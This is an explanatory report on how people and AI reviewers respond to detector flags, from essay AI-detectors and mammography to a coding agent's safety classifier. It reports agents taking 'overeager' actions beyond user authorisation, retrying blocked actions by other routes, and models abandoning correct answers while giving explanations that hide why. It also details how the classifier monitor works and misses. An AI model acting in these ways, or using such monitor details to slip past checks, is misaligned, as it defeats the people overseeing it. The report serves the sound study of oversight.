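ACU dropped the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. Internal documents show the university had known about problems for more than a year. Turnitin had warned that its reports might be wrong and shouldn't be the sole basis for action against a student.

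ACU was not the only university using such detectors. *Over a dozen unis are using AI to catch AI* (Bergin, 2025) found at least a dozen Australian universities using them, with no national approach. A tutor told UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, that tutors are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper check for AI takes about two hours. The same tutor described months-long backlogs and pressure to refer fewer cases. Under these conditions, a tutor can either pass on a flag unchecked or ignore it, neither of which requires judging the essay.

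Machine-written text is common, which should make the flags more reliable. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) cites Turnitin's estimate that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 were more than 80% AI-written. The estimate comes from Turnitin's own system, so it isn't an independent check on the detector. Suppose it is right, and a detector with the hypothetical error rates used earlier (95% sensitivity and 1% false alarms) checks 100,000 essays. It would correctly flag 9,500 and wrongly flag 900. About 91% of its flags would be correct, but 900 innocent students would still be under suspicion.

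Even a flag that correctly detects AI use doesn't prove misconduct. ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters*, a guide for staff, allows students to use AI where the assessment specifically authorises it. A flag on an essay written with that permission resembles many of the alerts security analysts review, which correctly detect harmless activity.

### Base rates, checks and the cost of error

The three records differ in most of the ways that should affect how people respond to a flag.

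| | Breast screening | 3CX app | University essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | About 6 cancers per 1,000 women | Unknown, but very low for signed updates | High for AI use, unknown for misconduct |
| Best independent check | Further imaging and biopsy | Comparing the files with clean copies, or asking the detector's maker | Drafts and a conversation, neither conclusive |
| Cost of acting on a false flag | Extra tests and worry | Disrupted telephone service | A delayed degree, a lost job or a wrongful penalty |
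| Cost of ignoring a true flag | A later cancer diagnosis | Intruders in the network | An undeserved mark and a gap in the student's knowledge |
| What people did | Accepted about half of the alerts | Often overrode them | Often treated them as grounds for an accusation |

Universities had by far the highest base rate, but their record is arguably the worst. By the formula in the earlier section on predictive value, penalising every flagged student in the 100,000-essay example would be right only if a false accusation were less than about 10.6 times as bad as letting an AI-written essay pass. Many people would say it is much worse than that. *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (Curtis and White, 2026) suggests that an accusation by itself can do serious harm.

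The screening programme had a low base rate but handled doubtful flags very well. Radiologists could act on an alert without being sure of it because recalling a woman led directly to tests that could show whether the flag was true. Blocking the 3CX app protected the customer but didn't reveal whether it contained malware. Accusing a student started an investigation, but much of it consisted of asking the student for evidence that might not exist.

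The person deciding also didn't always bear the consequences. A 3CX customer who left the app blocked would soon have heard complaints from colleagues, while an intrusion was a remote possibility, so an exception was tempting. When a university employee referred a flagged essay, most of the burden fell on the student. These incentives could explain why people dismissed flags in one case and acted on them in the other, even if they trusted the two detectors equally. Nobody measured that trust, so the records aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

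### Cases that nobody reports

Journalists and security companies have little reason to write about a dismissed alert unless it turns out to be true. Suppose businesses override 10,000 alerts about signed software in a year, and one of the alerts is true. The press would probably report only that one, so readers would think that overriding alerts always fails, when it is right 99.99% of the time. The policy could still be a bad one if that failure did enough damage, but the news reports wouldn't help us decide whether it was.

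The university cases have a similar bias. Students whom the university wrongly accused have much more reason to talk to a reporter than students whom it caught cheating. A reporter also wouldn't usually hear about a lecturer who saw a flag, talked to the student and quietly dropped the matter. The ABC's interviews therefore show that false accusations happened and how the university handled them, but not how common they were.

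When successes do get reported, the reports often come from people with something to sell. Palo Alto Networks, for example, contrasts customers who left its block on the 3CX app in place with others who overrode it. The comparison doesn't show how often its product blocks harmless software, or how many customers have good reasons to override a block.

PRAIM avoids most of this bias because it counted every alert, including those that came to nothing. Its follow-up may eventually show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. There seems to be no similar count of the exceptions that 3CX's customers created or the essays that lecturers decided not to refer.

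## People overseeing AI that is checked by AI

In an AI-checking-AI pipeline, one AI system does the work, another reviews it, and a person handles the cases the reviewer refers to them. Experiments suggest that people who have to approve every action stop few of the dangerous ones, and that an AI's wrong verdict misleads people more when it comes with reasons or a confidence score. Nobody seems to have measured how people handle the cases an AI reviewer refers to them, which is the situation closest to a radiologist receiving a tamper flag.

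### How auto mode works

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the user has to approve most of these actions, while in auto mode a second AI model, the classifier, reviews them instead. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions.

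Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later. A classifier reviews everything else, including most commands. It first quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it chooses to block, it reviews the same material again and reasons about the case before making a final decision.

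The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the program stops the agent and the user goes back to approving actions by hand. If no user is present, the program ends the run.

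### What a block is worth

In March 2026 Anthropic published the classifier's error rates. On 10,000 actions from its own employees' everyday work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The quick first step alone would have missed 6.6% of these, but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second step therefore removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more overeager actions through.

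The 17% represents about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected each action from a session in which an employee had refused it or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

How often a block is correct also depends on the base rate of dangerous actions, so the table uses three assumed values.

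| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Blocks | Share of blocks that are correct | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 48 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 123 | 68% | 17 |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five blocks in six are mistaken. This matters much less than it would in a hospital, because the agent usually just has to try again after a mistaken block. The harm is small largely because most blocks never involve a person. By the formula used for the radiologist, blocking is worthwhile if a dangerous action is more than about five times as bad as a needless retry, and deleting a database is clearly far worse than that.

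The cases that do reach a person should be more serious, but the classifier's false alarms aren't independent. After a mistaken block, the agent usually tries another route to the same goal, and the same classifier compares it with the same conversation. If the classifier is wrong about what the user wants, it may well block all three attempts, much as two similar detectors can repeat each other's errors. Three false alarms in a row are therefore more likely than they would be if they were independent, when the chance would be about one in 16 million. The limit of twenty blocks is easier to reach by accident. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong will reach it after about 5,000 actions.

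In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what they meant, so they can often check a block on the point that is hardest for the classifier. This helps only with mistaken blocks, because when the classifier misses a dangerous action, the action goes ahead and nobody asks the user.

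### Testers who approved dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The program never ran the command, so approving it did no damage.

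The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how much a person would add as a second check. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and classifiers. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have meant asking a person about every action.

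The testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This comes close to planting the same kind of threat early and late in a shift, which none of the studies of security analysts did, so it is better evidence of fatigue than they provide.

Anthropic's result still has other possible explanations. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands early and late, so they may have become more willing to approve everything without getting worse at telling harmless commands from dangerous ones. It also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Review times would help here. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the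 Loop* (2026) suggests treating shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate as a warning sign.

The experiment has other limits. Anthropic makes the product and had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have read the prompts more carefully if their own files had been at risk. Most importantly, no detector had flagged the dangerous command. It appeared in a prompt like all the others, so the experiment measures habitual approval rather than deference to a detector's verdict.

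A user whose agent has just been blocked three times has a reason for suspicion that the testers didn't have, and may be far more careful, at least at first. But the program then returns the user to manual approval, where the testers did so badly, and the old habit could come back in a long session. Neither of Anthropic's two articles reports how often cases reach a person or what the person decides.

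Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. In separate tests, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

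### Why people approve commands and reject plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve the prompts by reflex but scrutinize the plans.

The two percentages don't prove this, though it may be right. Most commands are harmless, so people should approve nearly all of them. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses 3% is refusing about 30 times as many as necessary. The 97% approval rate therefore doesn't show that people refuse too few commands, though the experiment suggests that they refuse the wrong ones. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

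Plans are also easier to judge than prompts, because a plan describes the work in the user's own terms, while a prompt shows a command that may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. A user who doesn't open the file can't judge the request by looking at it, just as a radiologist can't judge a flag on a well-erased tumour by looking at the scan.

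Many users have stopped reading prompts altogether. By June 2026, about 48% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that allowed any or nearly any command. These users deliberately stopped reviewing commands rather than losing attention through fatigue. Their choice may be reasonable if the prompts contain little useful information, but it leaves them unprotected unless something else checks the commands.

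### Verdicts, reasons and evidence

The raters in Google DeepMind's study did see an AI's verdict. They checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences, of which the most important were the 280 on which the AI was least confident. Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its web searches, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

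Raters working alone judged 67.3% of the 280 sentences correctly. Only one kind of help, searches with selected quotations, improved accuracy significantly, raising it to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this help scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for those working alone. The quotations did not lower accuracy when the verdict was wrong, as raters who had them scored 64.0% and those working alone scored 61.5%.

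Adding the reasoning and the verdict increased both the benefit when the AI was right and the harm when it was wrong. When the AI was right, raters scored 86%. When it was wrong, their odds of a correct answer fell by more than half, which would lower their accuracy from 61.5% to roughly 43%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A verdict with only a confidence score also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. A verdict by itself didn't, but the groups were small enough that a moderate effect could have been missed.

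Raters relied too much on the AI's reasoning and verdict even though they saw warnings in several places on the screen that its output could mislead them. They still did so in a further test where they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. One group saw two AI arguments for opposite conclusions. These raters didn't follow wrong verdicts, but they also did no better when the AI was right. They had twice as much text to read as anyone else and may have ignored it.

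The quotations stopped helping once the raters had practised. In that later round, people from the same pool judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly without help. Seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence for themselves, so the AI's output added little except errors. Some of the improvement may also have come from weaker raters dropping out.

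These results matter for any pipeline that refers uncertain cases to people, because the AI's verdict is least reliable on those cases. A designer could show the person the evidence and hide the verdict. That would be fairly easy for a coding agent, since the evidence is the command, the files it would affect and the user's instructions. A tamper detector has much less evidence to show, because marking a spot on healthy-looking lung reveals the verdict and adds only a location.

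### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

When a person doubts a verdict, investigating it can make things worse if they already know what the AI concluded. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

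In the first of two studies, 192 people answered four questions, discussed them with the AI and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the AI's 75%. Those who first saw arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest. Their advantage came from the questions the AI got wrong, which supports the idea that opposing arguments make people less deferential. In this study, the arguments did not cause the loss of useful advice that Jain and colleagues found.

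The second study gave people much better conditions for checking. The 106 freelancers each had 48 questions to answer over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read the AI's answer and its reasons, gave a second opinion, researched online for about 20 minutes, and then gave a final opinion. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in a group that earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer.

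Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People who expect the AI to be right may take any support for one of its claims as support for its conclusion. But the questions were hard, and some wrong answers may have looked convincing to anyone who researched them. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how confident people became in the same wrong answers when they hadn't seen the AI's view.

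The study included ten people who worked without AI. They were 73% accurate, about the same as the people who had the AI's answers, so the AI seems to have added nothing to 20 minutes of searching. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored lower than almost all of them. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the wide spread suggests that seeing the AI's answer pulled both strong and weak researchers towards the AI's level. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. People might defer even more to current models, whose errors are rarer and probably harder to spot.

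An investigation of a tamper flag isn't independent evidence if the investigator starts from the detector's verdict. A hospital technician who knows that a scan has been flagged may read an ordinary log entry as suspicious. The university staff who asked students for drafts were in a similar position. It would be safer for someone to examine the log without knowing which scans the detector had flagged.

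### How developers check their agents

In the experiments, researchers decided what people saw and when. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, instead asked 17 experienced developers how they check coding agents in their own work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the three researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They preferred to set limits beforehand, agree on a plan with the agent, break the work into small pieces and review the result. Some reviews were thorough, and one developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked. But agents produce a lot of code, and each correction can change other parts of it, so the developer may have to review everything again.

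Most of them therefore used shortcuts. They judged the agent's work by its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd. Each shortcut works only under some conditions. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and if the agent also wrote the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. An agent may also depart from its plan, which makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, even if people examine plans carefully.

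The developers deferred most when they knew least about the library or language they were using. One had to trust the agent about an unfamiliar software library and described the attitude as "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Another released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, having read every line and thought the code "looked legit". This shows that someone can read code without being able to check it. The developers' deference fits the evidence from pathology, where experts relied on AI more when they had less experience or confidence.

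One developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents, like two detectors, can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary because nobody can review everything an agent does. The interviews show how people think about oversight but do not measure how many errors they miss. The interviews also took place in July and August 2025, when developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now work for much longer without interruption, which leaves more for people to skim.

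### Who decides that the AI was wrong

All of these studies depend on knowing when the AI was wrong, which was easy when researchers had planted the error but can be difficult in real work. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement). An error rate such as the classifier's 17% therefore depends partly on whose idea of "overeager" the developers used.

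Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much this can matter. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis. Each student did the task twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI. The researchers scored the same answers against two standards: the labels that came with the public image collection, and the judgement of a panel of one radiologist and two trainees.

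| | Collection's labels (50 images) | Panel's labels (27 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers changed to right after seeing the AI | 184 | 61 |
| Right answers changed to wrong after seeing the AI | 59 | 40 |
| Answers that agreed with a wrong AI | 15.6% | 7.8% |

The panel found 23 of the images too ambiguous to classify, so the right-hand column leaves them out. The AI's benefit was significant when students were scored against the collection's labels but not, in the main analysis, when they were scored against the panel's judgments. Much of the apparent benefit came from the ambiguous images, where the AI had moved students towards the collection's labels. The AI had learned from labels in the same collection, so agreeing with it earned students credit whether or not those labels were right.

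The last row shows percentages of all answers, like the 7% in the study of tumour-cell estimates. When the AI was wrong, students agreed with it about 52% of the time by the first standard and 35% by the second.

The panel's labels weren't necessarily better, since its members agreed only slightly on the exact grade before discussing the images. The students had no medical training, so we can't infer from the study how radiologists would behave. But its lesson about measurement applies directly to tamper detectors. If a hospital judges its detector against scans that an earlier detector labelled, staff who follow the new one may seem to be right only because both detectors make the same mistakes.

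### When the AI itself defers

An AI reviewer can also give up a correct judgement when it receives bad information. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested this in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a small pilot with four of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images, then answered again after receiving a false finding that contradicted the image. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool the model could choose to use or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

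The table counts only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

| Model | Changed to the wrong answer after the tool's finding | Changed after the "radiologist's" finding |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The pilot can't show that the stronger models distrust machines and trust doctors, because the two findings differed in format as well as source. The radiologist's sentence was in the user's message, so the models may have been agreeing with the user. They saw the tool's finding only if they ran the tool. Sonnet 5 ran it in just eight of its 15 cases, so some of its apparent resistance came from never seeing the false claim.

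Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it seems mostly to have ignored the tool. Its good result with the tool therefore isn't evidence of good judgement either. Ignoring a tool protects a model when the tool is wrong but loses useful information when it is right, and the same is true for people who ignore every alarm.

The models' explanations are more worrying for human oversight because they almost never mentioned the conflict when a model gave up a correct answer. In 10 of the 11 combinations of model and condition, no explanation mentioned it, and in the other, two of 13 did. The models usually cited the image instead. In one case, Opus 5 first described the curve of the diaphragm as normal, but after the false finding it described the same image as showing "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". A person who read only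 the second explanation would think the model had based its conclusion on the image.

The pilot stopped after 20 cases, out of a planned maximum of 251, so none of its percentages is reliable. A single AI model judged whether the explanations mentioned a conflict, and no person checked its judgments. The instructions also didn't include a request to report disagreements, and including one might have changed the results. Still, if the pattern holds up, a pipeline could present two AI opinions as independent when one model had adopted the other's.

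Anthropic had reason to withhold the agent's explanations from its classifier, which became worse at catching overeager actions when it was given the agent's messages and tool results. A hospital that used one AI to check another's tamper flags could take the same precaution by having the second AI assess the scan before it received the first one's verdict.

### What carries over from medicine and security

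The arithmetic of rare events applies fully here, because it doesn't depend on who reads the flag. The advice to judge a flag by the consequences of acting on it also applies, which is why an automatic block can be sensible when accusing a hospital technician wouldn't be.

A wrong all-clear is dangerous here too, but how much a human reviewer would help varies greatly. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the AI had wrongly cleared. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. The analysts' only job was to judge emails, whereas the prompts interrupted the testers' other work. A company that stops people reviewing cleared items may therefore lose a valuable safeguard where reviewing is their only job, but almost no protection where it interrupts other work.

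The finding that people make good use of a quick check only partly applies to approving commands. Manzey's students almost never ignored an alarm when they could check it in eight seconds. Reading a command can take less time than that, yet most testers approved the dangerous one. The students' check always gave them the right answer, but a user may learn little about a command's effects from reading it. The students' alarms also stood out, whereas the approval requests came before almost every action.

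In radiology experiments, experience gave people some protection against wrong advice. That protection may not extend to people who oversee agents, because agents often work in languages, libraries or parts of a project that even an experienced developer doesn't know.

Studies of people overseeing coding agents are weaker evidence about tamper flags than the shared vocabulary suggests. A developer can usually settle a doubtful case by reading more code or asking the agent to stop, but a radiologist looking at a scan from which a tumour has been erased can't settle it without access to the logs. The studies of agents don't show whether people who know they can't check would defer more than Anthropic's testers did or ignore the flags, as many of von Schenk's judges did.

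Some features of these pipelines have no counterpart in medicine. A flagged scan does not change, but a blocked agent tries something else, and its later attempts may look more innocent without being safer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that wear people down with requests for approval or show them summaries that look harmless. An agent's reviewer may also face false alarms that somebody produced on purpose, whereas a hospital's false alarms come from an imperfect detector.

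Researchers could use Anthropic's own method to make the missing measurement. Just after the classifier had blocked the agent three times, they could swap in a dangerous command for some testers and a harmless one for others. They could then compare these testers' decisions with those of testers who saw the same commands without any blocks. If the blocks made testers refuse both kinds of command equally often, the testers would be deferring to the classifier. If testers refused mainly the dangerous commands, the blocks would have made them check the commands more carefully.

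## Tests of remedies, and what law requires

A hospital that wants better decisions about tamper flags can change what the radiologist sees, when they see it, or what else they can consult. Researchers have tested several remedies for over-reliance on AI, with mixed results. Most of these help people use their own judgement better, but a radiologist has little useful judgement about a well-forged scan. Signatures and stored originals look more promising because they don't depend on anyone seeing the forgery, though an attacker can get round them. So far the law does little to help. The EU's rule on over-reliance doesn't apply yet, and in American experiments mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had disagreed with a correct AI.

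### Withholding uncertain advice

In selective prediction, an AI gives no answer on the cases it is likely to get wrong and leaves them to a person. Developers usually evaluate this design by simulation, combining the AI's answers on some cases with people's unaided answers on the rest. This assumes that people who get no advice on a case decide as they would if there were no AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians, most of them doctors. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and decided which conditions to treat. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every condition. The other group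 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message didn't mean the patient was free of the condition.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a real condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

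Withholding the wrong advice got rid of nearly all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in untreated conditions was significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in this illness.

A real system would probably do worse. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong score, along with a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. A real system has to estimate which of its scores are wrong, so it will show some wrong scores and withhold more correct ones.

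It is uncertain why the clinicians took silence as an all-clear. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some read the message as "no diagnosis" despite the warning, or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. Habits from ordinary conversation may also play a part. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people often draw inferences from what a speaker leaves out. If a colleague lists two problems with a patient, we tend to assume there isn't a third. With most alarms, silence does mean that nothing is wrong, so treating it as an all-clear is usually a good habit.

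Experience with such tools may weaken this effect. When the AI withheld its advice, the rate of untreated conditions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by two points among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more doctors, and the researchers didn't test the difference for significance.

Reading a tamper detector's "no verdict" as an all-clear could be badly wrong. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a detector gives no verdict on 20% of altered scans and 2% of genuine ones, because altered scans more often get middling scores. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans with ten altered, it would give no verdict on about 202 scans, two of them altered. A scan with no verdict would therefore have about a 1% chance of having been altered, ten times the average for all scans. The hospital could avoid the misreading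 by having each "no verdict" trigger an action, such as an automatic check of the file's history.

### Recording a judgement first

Another remedy makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Someone who has already written down "no cancer" can't adopt the AI's "cancer" without noticing the disagreement. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

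Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews this research and cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, radiologists who answered first still switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about a third of the time.

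Committing to a first judgement would help little with tampering, even if it works for diagnosis, because that judgement may contain no information. Even after a warning, Mirsky's radiologists reported no erasure at 93% of the places where software had removed a cancer and at 78% of untouched places. The sample is far too small to conclude that erasure makes this answer more likely, but it gives no reason to think tampering less likely when a radiologist first answers "genuine". Committing to that answer could even do harm if it makes the radiologist more reluctant to act on a true flag.

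Hospitals still have reason to record a radiologist's diagnosis before showing the flag. The record preserves what the radiologist thought of the anatomy before the flag could influence them, and auditors can use it to see how often flags change diagnoses. It may also help the radiologist in court, for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy.

### Planting test items

Airports test their security screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who stop the bag see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who let it through see a message that they missed it. This gives screeners feedback and lets the airport measure their vigilance continuously, which it couldn't do with real bombs because they are too rare. Anthropic's test of whether people would approve a dangerous command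 worked on much the same principle.

Planted items also make threats seem more common. Suppose our hospital adds 100 altered scans from its archive to the 10,000 it already checks. The share of altered scans rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The detector raises about 204 flags, and 51% of them are on altered scans, up from 8.7%.

This could matter a great deal for people who answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true. A radiologist who did so would act on flags for nearly five of the ten real attacks, instead of fewer than one. The radiologist would also investigate about 51 false alarms instead of nine, and spend time on the planted scans. A flag outside the test set would still have an 8.7% chance of being true, so the hospital would be correcting one error with another. That seems defensible if a missed attack is bad enough, but the hospital shouldn't let staff think that attacks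 have become more common.

Staff may also start to treat flags as drills. In this example, planted scans produce ten times as many true flags as real attacks do, so a radiologist who guessed that a true flag was a test would usually be right. The radiologist must therefore not learn that a scan was planted until after acting on the flag.

When radiologists can't check a flag themselves, the test can measure whether they do what the hospital has asked, such as ordering a repeat scan or requesting the file's history, but not whether they spot the forgery. The hospital would also need to plant false flags on genuine scans, since otherwise someone who acted on every flag would get a perfect score. Each radiologist would need to see many planted flags. If ten radiologists split 100 evenly, the result for one who acted on eight of their ten would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

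Planting altered scans as a test is riskier in a hospital than planting test images at an airport, where the screener learns within seconds that the image was planted. An altered scan in a real patient's record could lead to real treatment. Using an archived scan under an invented name is safer, but a radiologist might recognise the test because the patient has no history. No hospital seems to have reported a trial of planted tampering.

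### Replacing perception with a record

*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. For tamper flags, this suggests giving the radiologist an easy check that doesn't rely on their eyes.

The most direct remedy is to add a digital signature when the image is captured, as RSNA recommends. The scanner signs the file with a secret key, and the viewing software checks the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who alters the scan can't sign the new version without the secret key.

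A digital signature can reveal only changes made after signing. Mirsky's hidden device altered scans after they left the scanner. A signature made inside the scanner would have exposed the change, but one added when the scan reached the archive would have certified the altered version. 3CX's attackers succeeded in the same way, by getting their malware into the app before the company signed it. Even a signature made inside the scanner can't show that a scan is authentic if malware has taken over the scanner's computer.

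A hospital can also compare the flagged scan with a stored original. Software subtracts one from the other, which cancels out the unaltered tissue and leaves the altered region, so the radiologist can see what triggered the flag. But if the attacker altered the scan before the hospital stored it, both copies will contain the same alteration and the comparison won't reveal it.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
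|---|---|---|
| Signature made in the scanner | Any change after signing | Changes before signing, a stolen key, or malware in the image viewer |
| Comparison with a stored original | Exactly where the two files differ | An alteration made before the hospital stored the original |
| Repeat scan | A tumour that somebody erased or added | An attack on the second scan too, or a real change in the body between scans |

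The last entry in the table matters mainly for added tumours. Some suspicious spots on the lung come from infections that clear up, so one that disappears before the second scan wasn't necessarily fake.

Software can check the signature on every scan at almost no cost, so a hospital needn't wait for a flag. But legitimate changes also break signatures. If staff or software had properly altered one in 200 genuine scans, for example to remove a name, our hospital would find about 50 broken signatures with harmless causes and at most ten from attacks. It could avoid most of these false alarms by signing each approved change as well. It would also need a rule for unsigned scans, because an attacker can remove a signature. Treating every unsigned scan as suspect would include old scans and scans from hospitals that don't sign theirs, which at first could be most of the scans that arrive from outside.

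### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the Act's rules on human oversight. Providers, the companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under paragraph 4(b), the design must help overseers remember that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, override its output and stop it.

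Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two or more people have each checked it independently and agreed that it is right, and those people must be trained, competent and authorised to do so. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

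None of these obligations applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A tamper detector sold as part of a medical device could fall into the second group, but a newsroom's detector probably falls into neither.

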